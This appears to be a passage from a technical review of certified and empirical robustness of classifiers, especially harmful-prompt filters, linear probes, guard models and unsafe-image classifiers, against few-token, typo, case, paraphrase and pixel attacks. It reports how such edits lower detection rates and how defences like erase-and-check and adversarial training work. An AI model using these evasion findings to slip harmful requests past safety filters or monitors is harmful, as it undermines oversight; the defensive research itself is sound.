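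In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) derived certificates for randomised ablation that are at least as large as Levine and Feizi's and sometimes larger. They also proved that, for the single most likely label, no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the network that classifies the copies. Further progress has to come from a better network or a different kind of vote.

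Jia and colleagues extended the method to classifiers that return several labels. On ImageNet, their version guaranteed that the correct label would stay among the top three for 69.2% of images after any change to five pixels. Converting an existing ℓ2 certificate into one for changed pixels gave only 9.0%.

### Voting over separate groups of features

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the random copies with fixed, non-overlapping groups of features. They trained a separate model on each group and let the models vote. Since each feature belongs to only one group, changing it can affect only one vote.

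Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two, so the number of changes the label withstands is half the gap, rounded down (with an adjustment for ties). If 15 of 21 models vote for one class and six for the other, the gap is nine and the certificate covers four changes, which would leave the vote at 11 to 10. The calculation uses no sampling, so the guarantee is certain. It also holds if the attacker has altered the same features throughout the training data.

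The method suits tabular data, where features differ in type and scale and the number of changed entries is a natural limit to set on an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on Weather, which predicts temperatures from features such as date and latitude, and on Ames, which predicts house prices. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 3 °C of the true value for Weather or within 15% for Ames. The table compares their method with Jia and colleagues' version of randomised ablation, each tuned for the largest median certificate.

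| Data set | Features | Ablation: certified changes | Ablation: accuracy | Separate groups: certified changes | Separate groups: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 75.2% | 4 | 76.1% |
| Ames | 352 | 1 | 67.2% | 3 | 65.5% |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 93.1% | 12 | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10 | 64.7% | 13 | 62.4% |

On the two tabular sets, Hammoudeh and Lowd's method used boosted decision trees. Randomised ablation generally can't use these, so its figures come from linear models. This does not explain the whole difference, because their method still did better when restricted to linear models. It is also much faster, taking 0.0001 seconds to certify a Weather prediction, compared with 0.31 seconds for ablation, which classified 100,000 copies of the input.

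The main weakness is that no model can combine features from different groups. If one group contains the date and another the latitude, no model can learn that January is warm in the southern hemisphere. Each group must also hold enough information to predict the label alone. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore gave each model pixels spread regularly across the picture, which worked much better than dividing them randomly. A short email would be difficult to classify because most groups would contain none of its words.

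With 180 models, the vote had a certified accuracy of 41.6% on CIFAR-10 against any change to 24 pixels. The sAT network, which Zhong and Liu trained on sparse attacks, cannot match this, because GRS reduced its accuracy to 34.8% by changing only 20 pixels. But sAT is far more accurate on unaltered images, at 84.5% compared with 62.4% for a vote of 115 models.

### Proofs for ordinary networks

One approach replaces the classifier with a vote. To prove that an ordinary network is resistant, a verifier (a program that searches for proofs) has to bound the network's margin over every allowed change. Most large-scale verifiers compute these bounds with linear functions.

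Many units in a network output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If z lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0 and 0.75(z + 1). The verifier bounds every unit in this way and works back through the layers to get a linear function of the pixels that is never larger than the margin. If the lowest value of this function is positive, the label cannot change.

Finding that lowest value is the linear problem again, solved by subtracting the k largest falls. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) compared this exact solution with two simpler ones. The ten-feature filter with weights of 3, 2, 1.5 and so on shows the difference. The harmful message scored 6, and the attacker may delete two features.

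| How the verifier treats the attack | Largest fall | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two features may change | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 |
| Scaled sum budget of 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 |
| Every feature may change | 10 | −4 |

Only the exact calculation proves that the message stays flagged. Letting every feature change, as is usual for dense attacks, here amounts to asking whether all possible images have the same label. The scaled sum budget gives much weaker bounds, because it lets the attacker use the whole budget on the best feature and push it past the end of its range. This happens even though Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that, for large inputs, the region this budget allows has almost the same volume as the smallest convex region containing all the allowed changes.

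The limits on the units introduce another error. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper limit is 0.75. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a proof often fails even when no attack exists. If z could fall only to −0.2, the error at z = 0 would be about 0.19. Verifiers therefore split the problem into cases with fewer possible changes, which narrows the range of z, and try to prove each case separately.

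Checking every set of five pixels in a 784-pixel image would mean trillions of cases. A covering design reduces the number by listing larger sets, chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them. For four pixels A, B, C and D, the sets ABC, ABD and BCD contain all six pairs, so three proofs replace six. If the proof for a larger set fails, the verifier splits that set with another covering design. Once it reaches sets of five pixels, it passes the remaining cases to an exact solver, which either finds an attack or proves that none exists.

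*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, a verifier that chooses among designs by predicting the sizes of their sets of pixels. It builds only the chosen design, one set at a time, to save memory. CoVerD lets all the pixels in a set change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen allowed only k of them to change, which made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest problems.

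### Five changed pixels

FocusBranch, the verifier of Deng and colleagues, adds another way to split the problem. It can fix one pixel as changed and let the other four be anywhere. A 784-pixel image has 784 such cases, and proving one covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels. If the proof fails, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel, then a third. Before starting, it tries a sample of cases to estimate whether this method or a covering design will be faster.

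Deng and colleagues tested it on 28 × 28 images of digits and clothing, with 100 images for each network. They first used σ-zero to search for attacks, then excluded the images with a known attack within the budget. The remaining images are the candidate instances. The results below are for five changed pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image. The strongest baseline is Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's improved CoVerD.

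| Networks | Neurons | Candidates | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected | 384–1,536 | 421 | 87.2% | 42.5% |
| Five convolutional | 3,604–4,504 | 319 | 85.9% | 61.4% |

Successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds for the fully connected networks and 151 seconds for the convolutional ones, on a server with four high-end graphics cards. The new way of splitting mainly helped with the fully connected networks. For the convolutional ones, FocusBranch benefited from processing many cases at once.

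The proved share is lower among all correctly classified images. About 61% had a proof of resistance, about 30% had a known attack, and the remaining 9% were undecided. This is still a much more complete picture than an attack alone can give. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch proved resistance for only 57% of the candidates.

Training can also make a network's resistance easier to prove without noticeably reducing the number of successful attacks. Deng and colleagues took a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons and trained a second version against few-pixel changes, using a method designed for provable resistance. Five-pixel attacks were known for about 30 of the 100 images in each version, but FocusBranch proved resistance for 87% of the candidates in the specially trained version and 69% in the original.

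Larger networks are still out of reach. Deng and colleagues tested a network with 34,688 neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with only three changed pixels and ten images each. They proved resistance for eight of nine candidates on the first network and four of five on the second. They describe the method as practical for networks with up to thousands of neurons.

### Certificates for harmful prompts

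Randomised ablation could in principle certify a text classifier against replaced words, but this is difficult for short texts. If each copy of a 12-word message keeps six words, any given word appears in half the copies, so replacing one word can overturn a unanimous vote. Keeping three words reduces that share to a quarter, but the classifier then has to judge the message from so few.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler method, erase-and-check, for filters that detect harmful prompts in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It covers attackers who add tokens (words or parts of words) to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. For every set of tokens the attacker could have added within the budget, erase-and-check deletes that set and runs the filter on the shortened prompt. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags the full prompt or any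 shortened version.

Suppose an attacker appends 15 tokens to a harmful prompt and the developer has chosen to erase up to 20 from the end. One of the shortened versions is then the original prompt. If the filter flags the original, the defence also flags the attacked prompt, whatever the 15 tokens are. One flagged version is enough, rather than a majority, because an attacker has no reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

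The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 prompts from the AdvBench collection, using the language model Llama 2 as the filter. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, detected all 120 test prompts, but this result is less general than it looks because the training prompts came from the same collection. A filter that flagged everything would also have a certified rate of 100%, so the certified rate means little without the false positive rate.

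Both the computing cost and the false positives depend on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 30-token prompt and up to six added tokens, the filter has to check:

- 7 versions if the added tokens are all at the end.
- 166 versions if they form one block anywhere in the prompt.
- 768,212 versions if they can be scattered.

Kumar and colleagues measured the following results for the DistilBERT filter on 120 harmless prompts:

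| Added tokens | Maximum erased | Harmless prompts flagged | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 30 | 1.7% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered | 2 | 0% | 0.32 s |
| Scattered | 4 | 0% | 4.59 s |
| Scattered | 6 | 0.8% | 28.11 s |

When the filter erased up to 20 tokens from the end of each prompt, it flagged 2% of harmless prompts with DistilBERT and 3% with Llama 2. These rates are uncertain because the sample was small. In the table, a rate of 0.8% represents one prompt and 1.7% represents two. ChatGPT also wrote the harmless prompts, which may be easier to classify than those of real users.

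Part of a harmless prompt can look harmful, which can cause false positives. Deleting "stop someone from" from "How do I stop someone from stealing my car?" leaves a request for help with theft. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to reduce this problem. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster than DistilBERT's as the number of shortened versions grew.

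They also tested variants that need less computation. One checks a random 30% of the shortened versions and caught more than 90% of prompts with tokens added by a gradient-based attack, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. It has no certificate, however, because it may skip the version with exactly the added tokens removed.

Erase-and-check does not cover replaced or deleted words. If an attacker replaces "bomb" with "b0mb", erasing the new word leaves a prompt without "bomb", which the filter may not flag. Rewriting the whole request also avoids the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues cite a method by Ye and colleagues that certifies text classifiers against replacements from a fixed list of synonyms, but an attacker can use words outside the list. The linear bounds of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also apply to replaced words if the classifier turns each word into numbers independently of the others.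 Deng and colleagues consider such direct proofs still difficult for language models because the models are large and nonlinear.

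## Do the linear results apply to text and image safety classifiers?

The linear results apply almost unchanged to filters that count words, but much less well to other safety classifiers. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations inside a language model, but changing one word can shift thousands of those activations at once, so the argument for an ℓ∞ penalty no longer holds. Fine-tuned language models and deep image classifiers are not linear, so the linear results can only help in choosing what to test on them.

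### Kinds of safety classifier

Word-count filters for harmful prompts work like spam filters. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained several as baselines, using logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty.

A linear probe is also a linear classifier, but its features are a language model's activations. The model splits text into tokens and computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for each token at every layer. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's activations by the same set of weights and averages the results over the text. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

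Fine-tuned language models, often called guard models, take the text itself as input. Llama Guard returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" (*TRACE*, 2026), and Qwen3Guard adds "controversial" (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). For images, a developer can use an ordinary deep classifier or a model that classifies images and text together, such as *ProGuard* (2025).

| Assumption | Word-count filter | Linear probe | Fine-tuned language model | Image classifier |
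|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edit changes a few fixed features | Mostly | No, it shifts many activations | No, later tokens can move | Yes, for pixels |
| Each feature has a simple limit | Yes, for word presence | No | No, a whole embedding changes | Yes, black to white |
| The score is linear | Yes | In the activations only | No | No |

Some systems combine these classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe monitors every exchange with the model and sends about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned language model. The system then classifies those exchanges using a weighted sum of the two scores. A proof that the probe's score stays above its threshold would therefore guarantee only that the exchange reaches the second classifier.

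### Fixed features

The theory assumes that the attacker changes k features from a fixed list. In a word-count filter, inserting a word raises one count, but replacing a word can change two, because the old word's count falls and the new word's count rises. Replacing k words can therefore change up to 2k features.

A single edit can change more features when a classifier uses character sequences rather than words. Tsatsos's best text-only classifier uses sequences of three to five characters within words. A character in the middle of a long word belongs to 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 such sequences, so changing it can remove 12 and create 12 new ones. If the features are plain counts, the score is still linear in them, and the developer can add up the effects of all 24 changes. But one changed character can now shift the score by more than the largest single weight.

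For a language model, position matters too. Adding "please" to the start of a six-word prompt moves all six words, so one insertion changes seven positions. A limit on the number of changed positions therefore doesn't describe an attacker who can insert words. Erase-and-check avoids this problem by deleting possible additions instead of comparing positions.

An edit can change the number of tokens even if it doesn't insert a word. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of edit. Token substitution and token shuffling always preserved the token count, but typos, other character changes, replaced words and synonyms could change it. Cutting the original and edited texts to the same length did not realign their tokens.

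A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, often splits a misspelled word differently because the misspelling is not in its vocabulary. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that corrupting a given share of characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting the same share of words. Part of this gap arises because a text has more characters than words, so the same share means more edits.

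*SuTRA* (2026) measured how many tokens a word keeps after a small change in spelling or grammatical form. On a scale where 1 means identical tokens, byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a tokeniser, scored 0.386 in Hindi and 0.305 in Marathi. In *TokSuite* (2025), tokenisers that keep whole words together tended to be more vulnerable to such changes than those that use smaller pieces.

### Bounded changes

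A language model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. Replacing one token replaces the whole list, which can contain 4,096 numbers. The attack is therefore sparse if the budget is measured in tokens but dense if it is measured in numbers.

The change is large but limited, because the new embedding must come from the model's vocabulary. If the score were linear in the embeddings, with separate weights for each position, the developer could work out how far the worst k replacements could lower it by trying every token at each position, recording the largest fall in the score for each position, and adding up the k largest falls. For example, if the largest falls at three positions were 2, 1.2 and 0.7, two replacements could lower the score by at most 3.2. This is the top-k calculation with whole tokens in place of single features.

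### Linearity and the size of the search

In a word-count filter without scaling, replacing "person" with "process" changes the score by the same amount in every text. In a language model, the effect depends on the surrounding words, because each token's activations depend on other tokens. In most large language models, those are the earlier tokens, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *False Sense of Security*. Some guard models, including *GLiGuard* (2026), process text in both directions, so changing a word can also affect the activations of earlier words.

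Self-attention, the part of the model that combines information from different tokens, makes general bounds difficult. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard self-attention can amplify a small change without limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A finite vocabulary limits the size of the embeddings, but the amplification can still grow with the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) found that it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length on real text and with the square root on text designed to be difficult. At those rates, making a text 16 times as long would double the amplification on real text and quadruple it on the difficult text. These figures are for one self-attention layer, and a language model has many.

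Without linearity, a developer can't find the worst edit by ranking the effects of single changes. A 100-token text has 4,950 pairs of positions. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each position in a pair can take 49,999 other tokens, so the number of texts with exactly two substitutions is

4,950 × 49,999² ≈ 12 trillion.

Checking 1,000 of them per second would take nearly 400 years.

Spreading evidence over many features may still be useful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that compares how well the whole text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Training therefore covers every token in the text being judged, instead of relying on the most revealing fragments. This loosely resembles giving a linear filter more even weights, but it doesn't limit the influence of any one token.

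### The linear probe

After the word-count filter, a linear probe seems the classifier most likely to fit the theory. Its score is w·x + b, and developers commonly train it with an ℓ2 penalty. Tsatsos does this, as does *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), which uses probes to detect harmful behaviour.

Xu and colleagues' exact equivalence does not hold for Tsatsos's probes. The theorem assumes that the training data are not separable, but the probes' data almost certainly are, because the probes use between 3,584 and 5,120 activations as features and were trained on only 450 prompts. The theorem also uses the hinge loss, while these probes use the logistic loss. The logistic loss rises by less than the margin falls, so a penalty proportional to the norm of the weights gives only an upper bound on how much an attack can increase the loss.

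Tsatsos divides each activation by its standard deviation over the training prompts before fitting the probe. The penalty therefore corresponds to an attacker whose budget is measured in standard deviations and who can move an activation further if it varies more across those prompts. This scaling prevents the few activations with very large values from dominating the probe, but a typo does not necessarily move activations in proportion to their standard deviations.

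David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured what a typo does to the activations of three language models. They replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. At the altered token, the activations rotated by 43° to 56° on average, while their overall length stayed about the same. If the length is R, a rotation by an angle θ moves them a distance of

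2R sin(θ/2),

which is 0.73R to 0.94R here. About ten tokens later, the rotation was less than 15% as large. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, it was 4.7° at a distance of ten tokens, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.08R.

These angles measure how far the activations move, but not how the movement is divided among them. The model's layers mix the activations repeatedly, so changing one token will usually alter nearly all of the activations, which are the probe's input features. An ℓ∞ penalty on the weights protects against a large change to one activation, but an attacker who edits text can't make that change without altering other activations too.

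A probe with two activations shows why the direction of the shift matters. Suppose a harmful prompt has activations of 3 and 1. Each of these sets of weights gives it a score of 6:

| Weights | Largest absolute weight | Fall if both activations drop by 1 | Fall if the first drops by 1 and the second rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, −3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

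The ℓ∞ penalty favours the first probe, which is the best choice if edits shift the activations in opposite directions but the worst if they lower both. If the attacker can make either kind of edit, the second probe, with its concentrated weights, is the safest because its score never falls by more than 2.

The matching penalty therefore depends on the set of shifts that edits can produce. If edits can move the activations equally far in every direction, the penalty is the ordinary ℓ2 norm. If only a few shifts are possible, the penalty is the largest fall in the classifier's score that any of them causes. A developer could also edit many prompts, record each shift δ, and penalise the average of (w·δ)². This would reduce the weights in directions where edits often move the activations, but it wouldn't limit the worst case.

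The ℓ2 norm gives a valid bound for a shift in any direction, but the bound may be very loose because changes to the input can reach only part of the space of possible activations (*APEX*, 2026). The guarantee for kernel classifiers was loose for the same reason.

David and colleagues leave open whether the shifts caused by typos have a common direction. If they do, a developer could make the probe insensitive to that direction, but the probe would lose accuracy if the direction also carried evidence of harm. The shifts may also vary from prompt to prompt, and then no single penalty on the weights would correspond exactly to the attack.

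A one-word edit can still change many features even when a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as combinations of a few learned features. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the active features by roughly 30%.

The result also depends on which tokens the probe reads. A probe on the last token responds only to the shift at that token, while one that averages over 100 tokens gives each token's shift a weight of 1/100. Dropping the most extreme token scores, as a truncated classifier does, would not remove the whole effect of an edit, because in a left-to-right model, changing token 40 of 100 can alter the scores of that token and the 60 after it. Most of those changes may be small, so truncation could still help.

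Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead uses the highest token score from each of several sets of weights. To lower one of these maxima, an attacker must lower every token score that exceeds the new value. This may help when evidence of harm appears in several places, but the probe is not linear.

### Edits that preserve the harmful content

The uncertainty set should include only edits that preserve the meaning of the request, because an attacker gains nothing by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. XSTest, the collection of prompts that Tsatsos used for training, contains pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". A classifier that gave the same label to any two prompts differing by at most two or three words would mislabel one of these.

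This restriction greatly reduces the search. If each token in the 100-token text had ten acceptable substitutes, there would be 4,950 × 10² = 495,000 variants with two substitutions. At 1,000 checks per second, a developer could test them all in just over eight minutes. If the classifier flagged every variant, that would prove it resists these particular edits, but not rewording outside the list.

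Typos usually satisfy the restriction. David and colleagues used a language model to compare 594 pairs of answers to original and misspelled prompts, and it labelled 94.6% of the pairs as answering the same request. The edits included both a few typos per message and heavy misspelling of every second word.

Disguising a request more thoroughly can make it less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguise on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% with the two methods. They caution that attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

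For a linear filter, the usual bounds are conservative when edits must preserve the request, because a proof that covers every replacement of two words also covers the replacements that preserve the request. But training against every replacement includes edits that no attacker wants, which can reduce accuracy for no benefit. Replacing words only within Li and Vorobeychik's groups of interchangeable words is closer to what a real attacker would do.

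### Pixels, patches and captions

Images fit the first two assumptions better than text does. The grid of pixels is fixed, and each colour value has a minimum and a maximum. An attacker who alters scattered pixels, adds a patch or overlays a caption nevertheless makes very different changes:

| Change to a 224 × 224 image | Pixels changed, at most | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scattered pixels | 20 | 0.04% |
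| A 50 × 50 patch | 2,500 | 5% |
| A solid caption strip, 24 pixels high | 5,376 | 10.7% |

A count budget describes the scattered pixels well but is far too broad for the patch. It would let the attacker change any 2,500 pixels, while a patch of this size has only 30,625 possible positions. Certificates from randomised ablation are far too small to cover such a patch. A better uncertainty set would list the possible positions and allow any colours within the patch.

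Shrinking an image by averaging before it reaches the classifier also weakens scattered changes much more than it weakens a large patch or a readable caption. If a system shrinks an 896 × 896 upload to 224 × 224 this way, each new pixel averages 16 old ones, so changing one old pixel moves the new one by at most a sixteenth of its range.

A caption can also change what an image means. Adding "for sale" to a photograph of a weapon may turn a harmless picture into a prohibited advertisement, so the classifier should sometimes change its label. A model that processes images and text together may treat the caption as words, so a single changed letter could matter more than hundreds of changed background pixels. For such a model, a limit on changed pixels is a poor guide to how much the caption can affect the label. Tests would need to vary the caption's wording, size and position.

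## How do safety classifiers perform when inputs change slightly?

A few typos can make a text safety classifier miss many more harmful messages, but the effect varies widely between models. In one test, about three typing errors per prompt cut a linear probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Most unsafe-image classifiers fail when tiny changes are spread across the whole image, but apparently no one has published a test of them with a few changed pixels or a patch. Training on varied examples, normalising text and combining classifiers can all help, although researchers have mostly tested these defences against random or ready-made changes. An attacker who chooses the edits can do more damage. Changing about 7% of the words is often enough to defeat a toxicity classifier, according to *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024).

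### Ordinary typing errors

David and colleagues trained a linear probe on unedited prompts to detect malicious ones, then tested it on prompts with one to five character edits, such as misspellings, wrong capitals and punctuation errors. They measured its detection rate (the share of harmful inputs it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags).

| False positive rate | Detection rate, clean prompts | Detection rate, with typos |
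|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The typos raised the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed from 2.6% to 14.6%, at a false positive rate of 1%. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925, so a developer who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the problem. The typos pushed malicious prompts below the threshold more often than they pushed harmless ones above it, and moving the threshold could not restore both the original miss rate and the original false positive rate.

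These figures describe everyday errors, so deliberately chosen typos could lower the detection rate further. The probe also reads the activations at a single position. The effect of a typo fades within about ten tokens, so the detection rate might fall less with a probe that averages over the whole text.

### Guard models on altered text

In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) compared guard models on 900 Polish texts, 700 harmful and 200 safe. They then made 1 to 20 random character edits to each text, such as typos, missing accents and scanning errors. Ten edits can touch most words of a short sentence, so the test mixes sparse changes with heavy ones.

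The models' scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe texts. The F1 score for harmful texts combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags. In the table, "all data" means 6,487 manually labelled Polish examples plus about 143,500 from two other collections.

| Model | Clean text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the 6,487 examples | 0.927 | 0.913 |
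| HerBERT, trained on all data | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with one example per category | 0.847 | 0.805 |
| Llama Guard 3, original | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on all data | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1, with one example per category | 0.841 | 0.542 |

When the text was altered, the score of HerBERT, a small Polish language model, fell far less than those of most of the larger models. The retrained Llama Guard scored 0.011 higher than the first HerBERT on clean text but 0.099 lower on altered text, so a developer who chose by the clean score would have picked Llama Guard. Lowd and Meek's spam filters posed the same problem, since the more accurate of the two had the more exploitable words.

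More training data did not reliably improve scores on altered text. It raised Llama Guard's score from 0.782 to 0.814 but lowered HerBERT's from 0.913 to 0.879, even though HerBERT's score on unaltered text improved.

Krasnodębska and colleagues did not report false positive rates separately, and models with very different rates can have the same macro F1. On this test set, a guard model would score 0.75 if it missed 200 of the 700 harmful texts and flagged no safe ones, or if it caught every harmful text but flagged 119 of the 200 safe ones. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4.1 missed harmful texts after the edits or began to flag safe ones.

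When inputs change slightly, a safety classifier can miss more harmful requests and flag more harmless ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports these two errors separately for its Russian and English guard model on requests with altered letter case. This change affects the whole text, so it is not sparse.

| Letter case | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 1.6% |
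| All lower case | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All upper case | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random | 13.6% | 19.3% |

The figures for the original case come from a larger set of harmless requests, so the rise in false positives is less certain than the rise in missed requests. Converting every request to lower case first may be a simple remedy, because random capitals would then have no effect and the model does almost as well on lower-case text as on the original.

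Another way to isolate the effect of an edit is to count only the texts that a model classified correctly before the edit. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) includes this measure in its comparison of 12 models on original and visually altered Chinese texts, which covers 176,916 paired evaluations in total. Moderation was systematically worse on the altered texts. Some models misread the altered characters, some read them but did not recover the intended message, and some recovered the message but misjudged it.

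*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) defines two measures for text classifiers in general, both concerning an attacker who can replace just one word. The first is how capable a particular word is of flipping predictions, and the second is how well the classifier resists any single replacement. In a word-count filter, capping the largest weight would directly limit the first measure, but for a fine-tuned language model, a developer has to estimate that measure by trying replacements.

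### Rewrites and unfamiliar prompts

Many robustness tests rewrite the whole text, so they provide little evidence of resistance to a few edits. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested four commercial moderation services on online comments with both small and large changes. Translating one sentence of a comment into German and back left most labels unchanged. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text, three of the four services reclassified most of the unsafe comments as safe. The then-current version of OpenAI's service flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before paraphrasing.

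Some of these label changes were correct. Achara and Chhabra checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand and found that paraphrasing had made 16 of them harmless. This explains part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

Their summary measure can also understate the problem. It compares the share of comments flagged before and after the change, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a service stopped flagging 50 harmful comments and started flagging 50 harmless ones, the measure would be zero.

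*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examines a related weakness, where a guard model's verdict on an answer depends on how the answer is phrased. It proposes training the guard to give paraphrases the same verdict, without new human labels. The paper presents consistency under natural variation as a prerequisite for resisting deliberate attacks.

A guard model's accuracy on unedited prompts may overstate how well it handles new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the training data. If so, tests that edit those prompts may partly measure how well a model recognises memorised text,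 so developers should also test edits to new prompts.

### Unsafe-image classifiers

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven classifiers that detect violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe images. It used only dense attacks, which could change every colour value in an image by up to 1% of its range, or about two and a half of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

The table shows the share of real-world images that each classifier still labelled correctly after the change, counting only those it had labelled correctly before. FGSM takes a single gradient step, while PGD and DeepFool take up to 100.

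| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |

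Qu and colleagues summarise each row by its average, which gives Q16 a robust accuracy of 41.7%. An attacker would use whichever attack works best, so the lowest figure in the row, 0.2% for Q16, is a better guide to robustness. Random noise hardly affects any of the classifiers, so including it raises the average.

LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which describe images in words, did much better under PGD. They are also harder to attack, because the attack must steer a written answer that a second model classifies as safe or unsafe. A stronger attack might therefore find more failures, as one did with the sTRADES network.

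Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled images. Under every attack, the fine-tuned model kept at least 92.6% of its correct labels on held-out images from the same collection and at least 88.4% on a different set of AI-generated images. It improved without training on attacked images. However, it may not withstand large changes to a few pixels, since training image networks against dense attacks gave them little protection against 20 changed pixels.

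Dense changes can cause false positives too. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that changes of up to 8/255 per colour value can make multimodal guard models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, flag harmless images.

Unsafe-image classifiers may well be as vulnerable as other image networks to changes in a few pixels. An ordinary ImageNet classifier kept only 3.3% accuracy after an attack on 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels. Several of Qu and colleagues' unsafe-image classifiers also build on networks that were not trained to resist attacks. But these classifiers have only two classes, and their margins may differ, so the ImageNet figure is not enough to determine their robust accuracy.

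### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training for a guard model works much as it does for an image network. *DARWIN* (2026) starts from Qwen3Guard and tries a limited number of times to disguise each training prompt so that the current guard misclassifies it. It then trains the guard on both the disguised prompt and the original, which helps the guard stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

DARWIN disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If only harmful prompts had unusual formatting, the guard could learn to flag the formatting instead of recognising the harmful request, which would raise the false positive rate.

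*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to 1.26 million synthetic prompts. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but come close to a forbidden topic, and the rest are ordinary. The matched pairs are meant to teach the guard which differences in wording matter, so that it doesn't treat every mention of a sensitive subject as harmful.

A system can also look up examples when it classifies an input. *Class-RAG* (2024) retrieves reference examples and gives them to the classifier along with the text. Its authors tested eight kinds of alteration, including typos, changed case and split words, on two test sets. Higher scores are better:

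| Test set | References | Unaltered | Typos | Average over the eight alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P++ | none | 0.377 | 0.236 | 0.294 |
| I2P++ | 8 | 0.839 | 0.779 | 0.706 |
| UD | none | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| UD | 8 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.979 |

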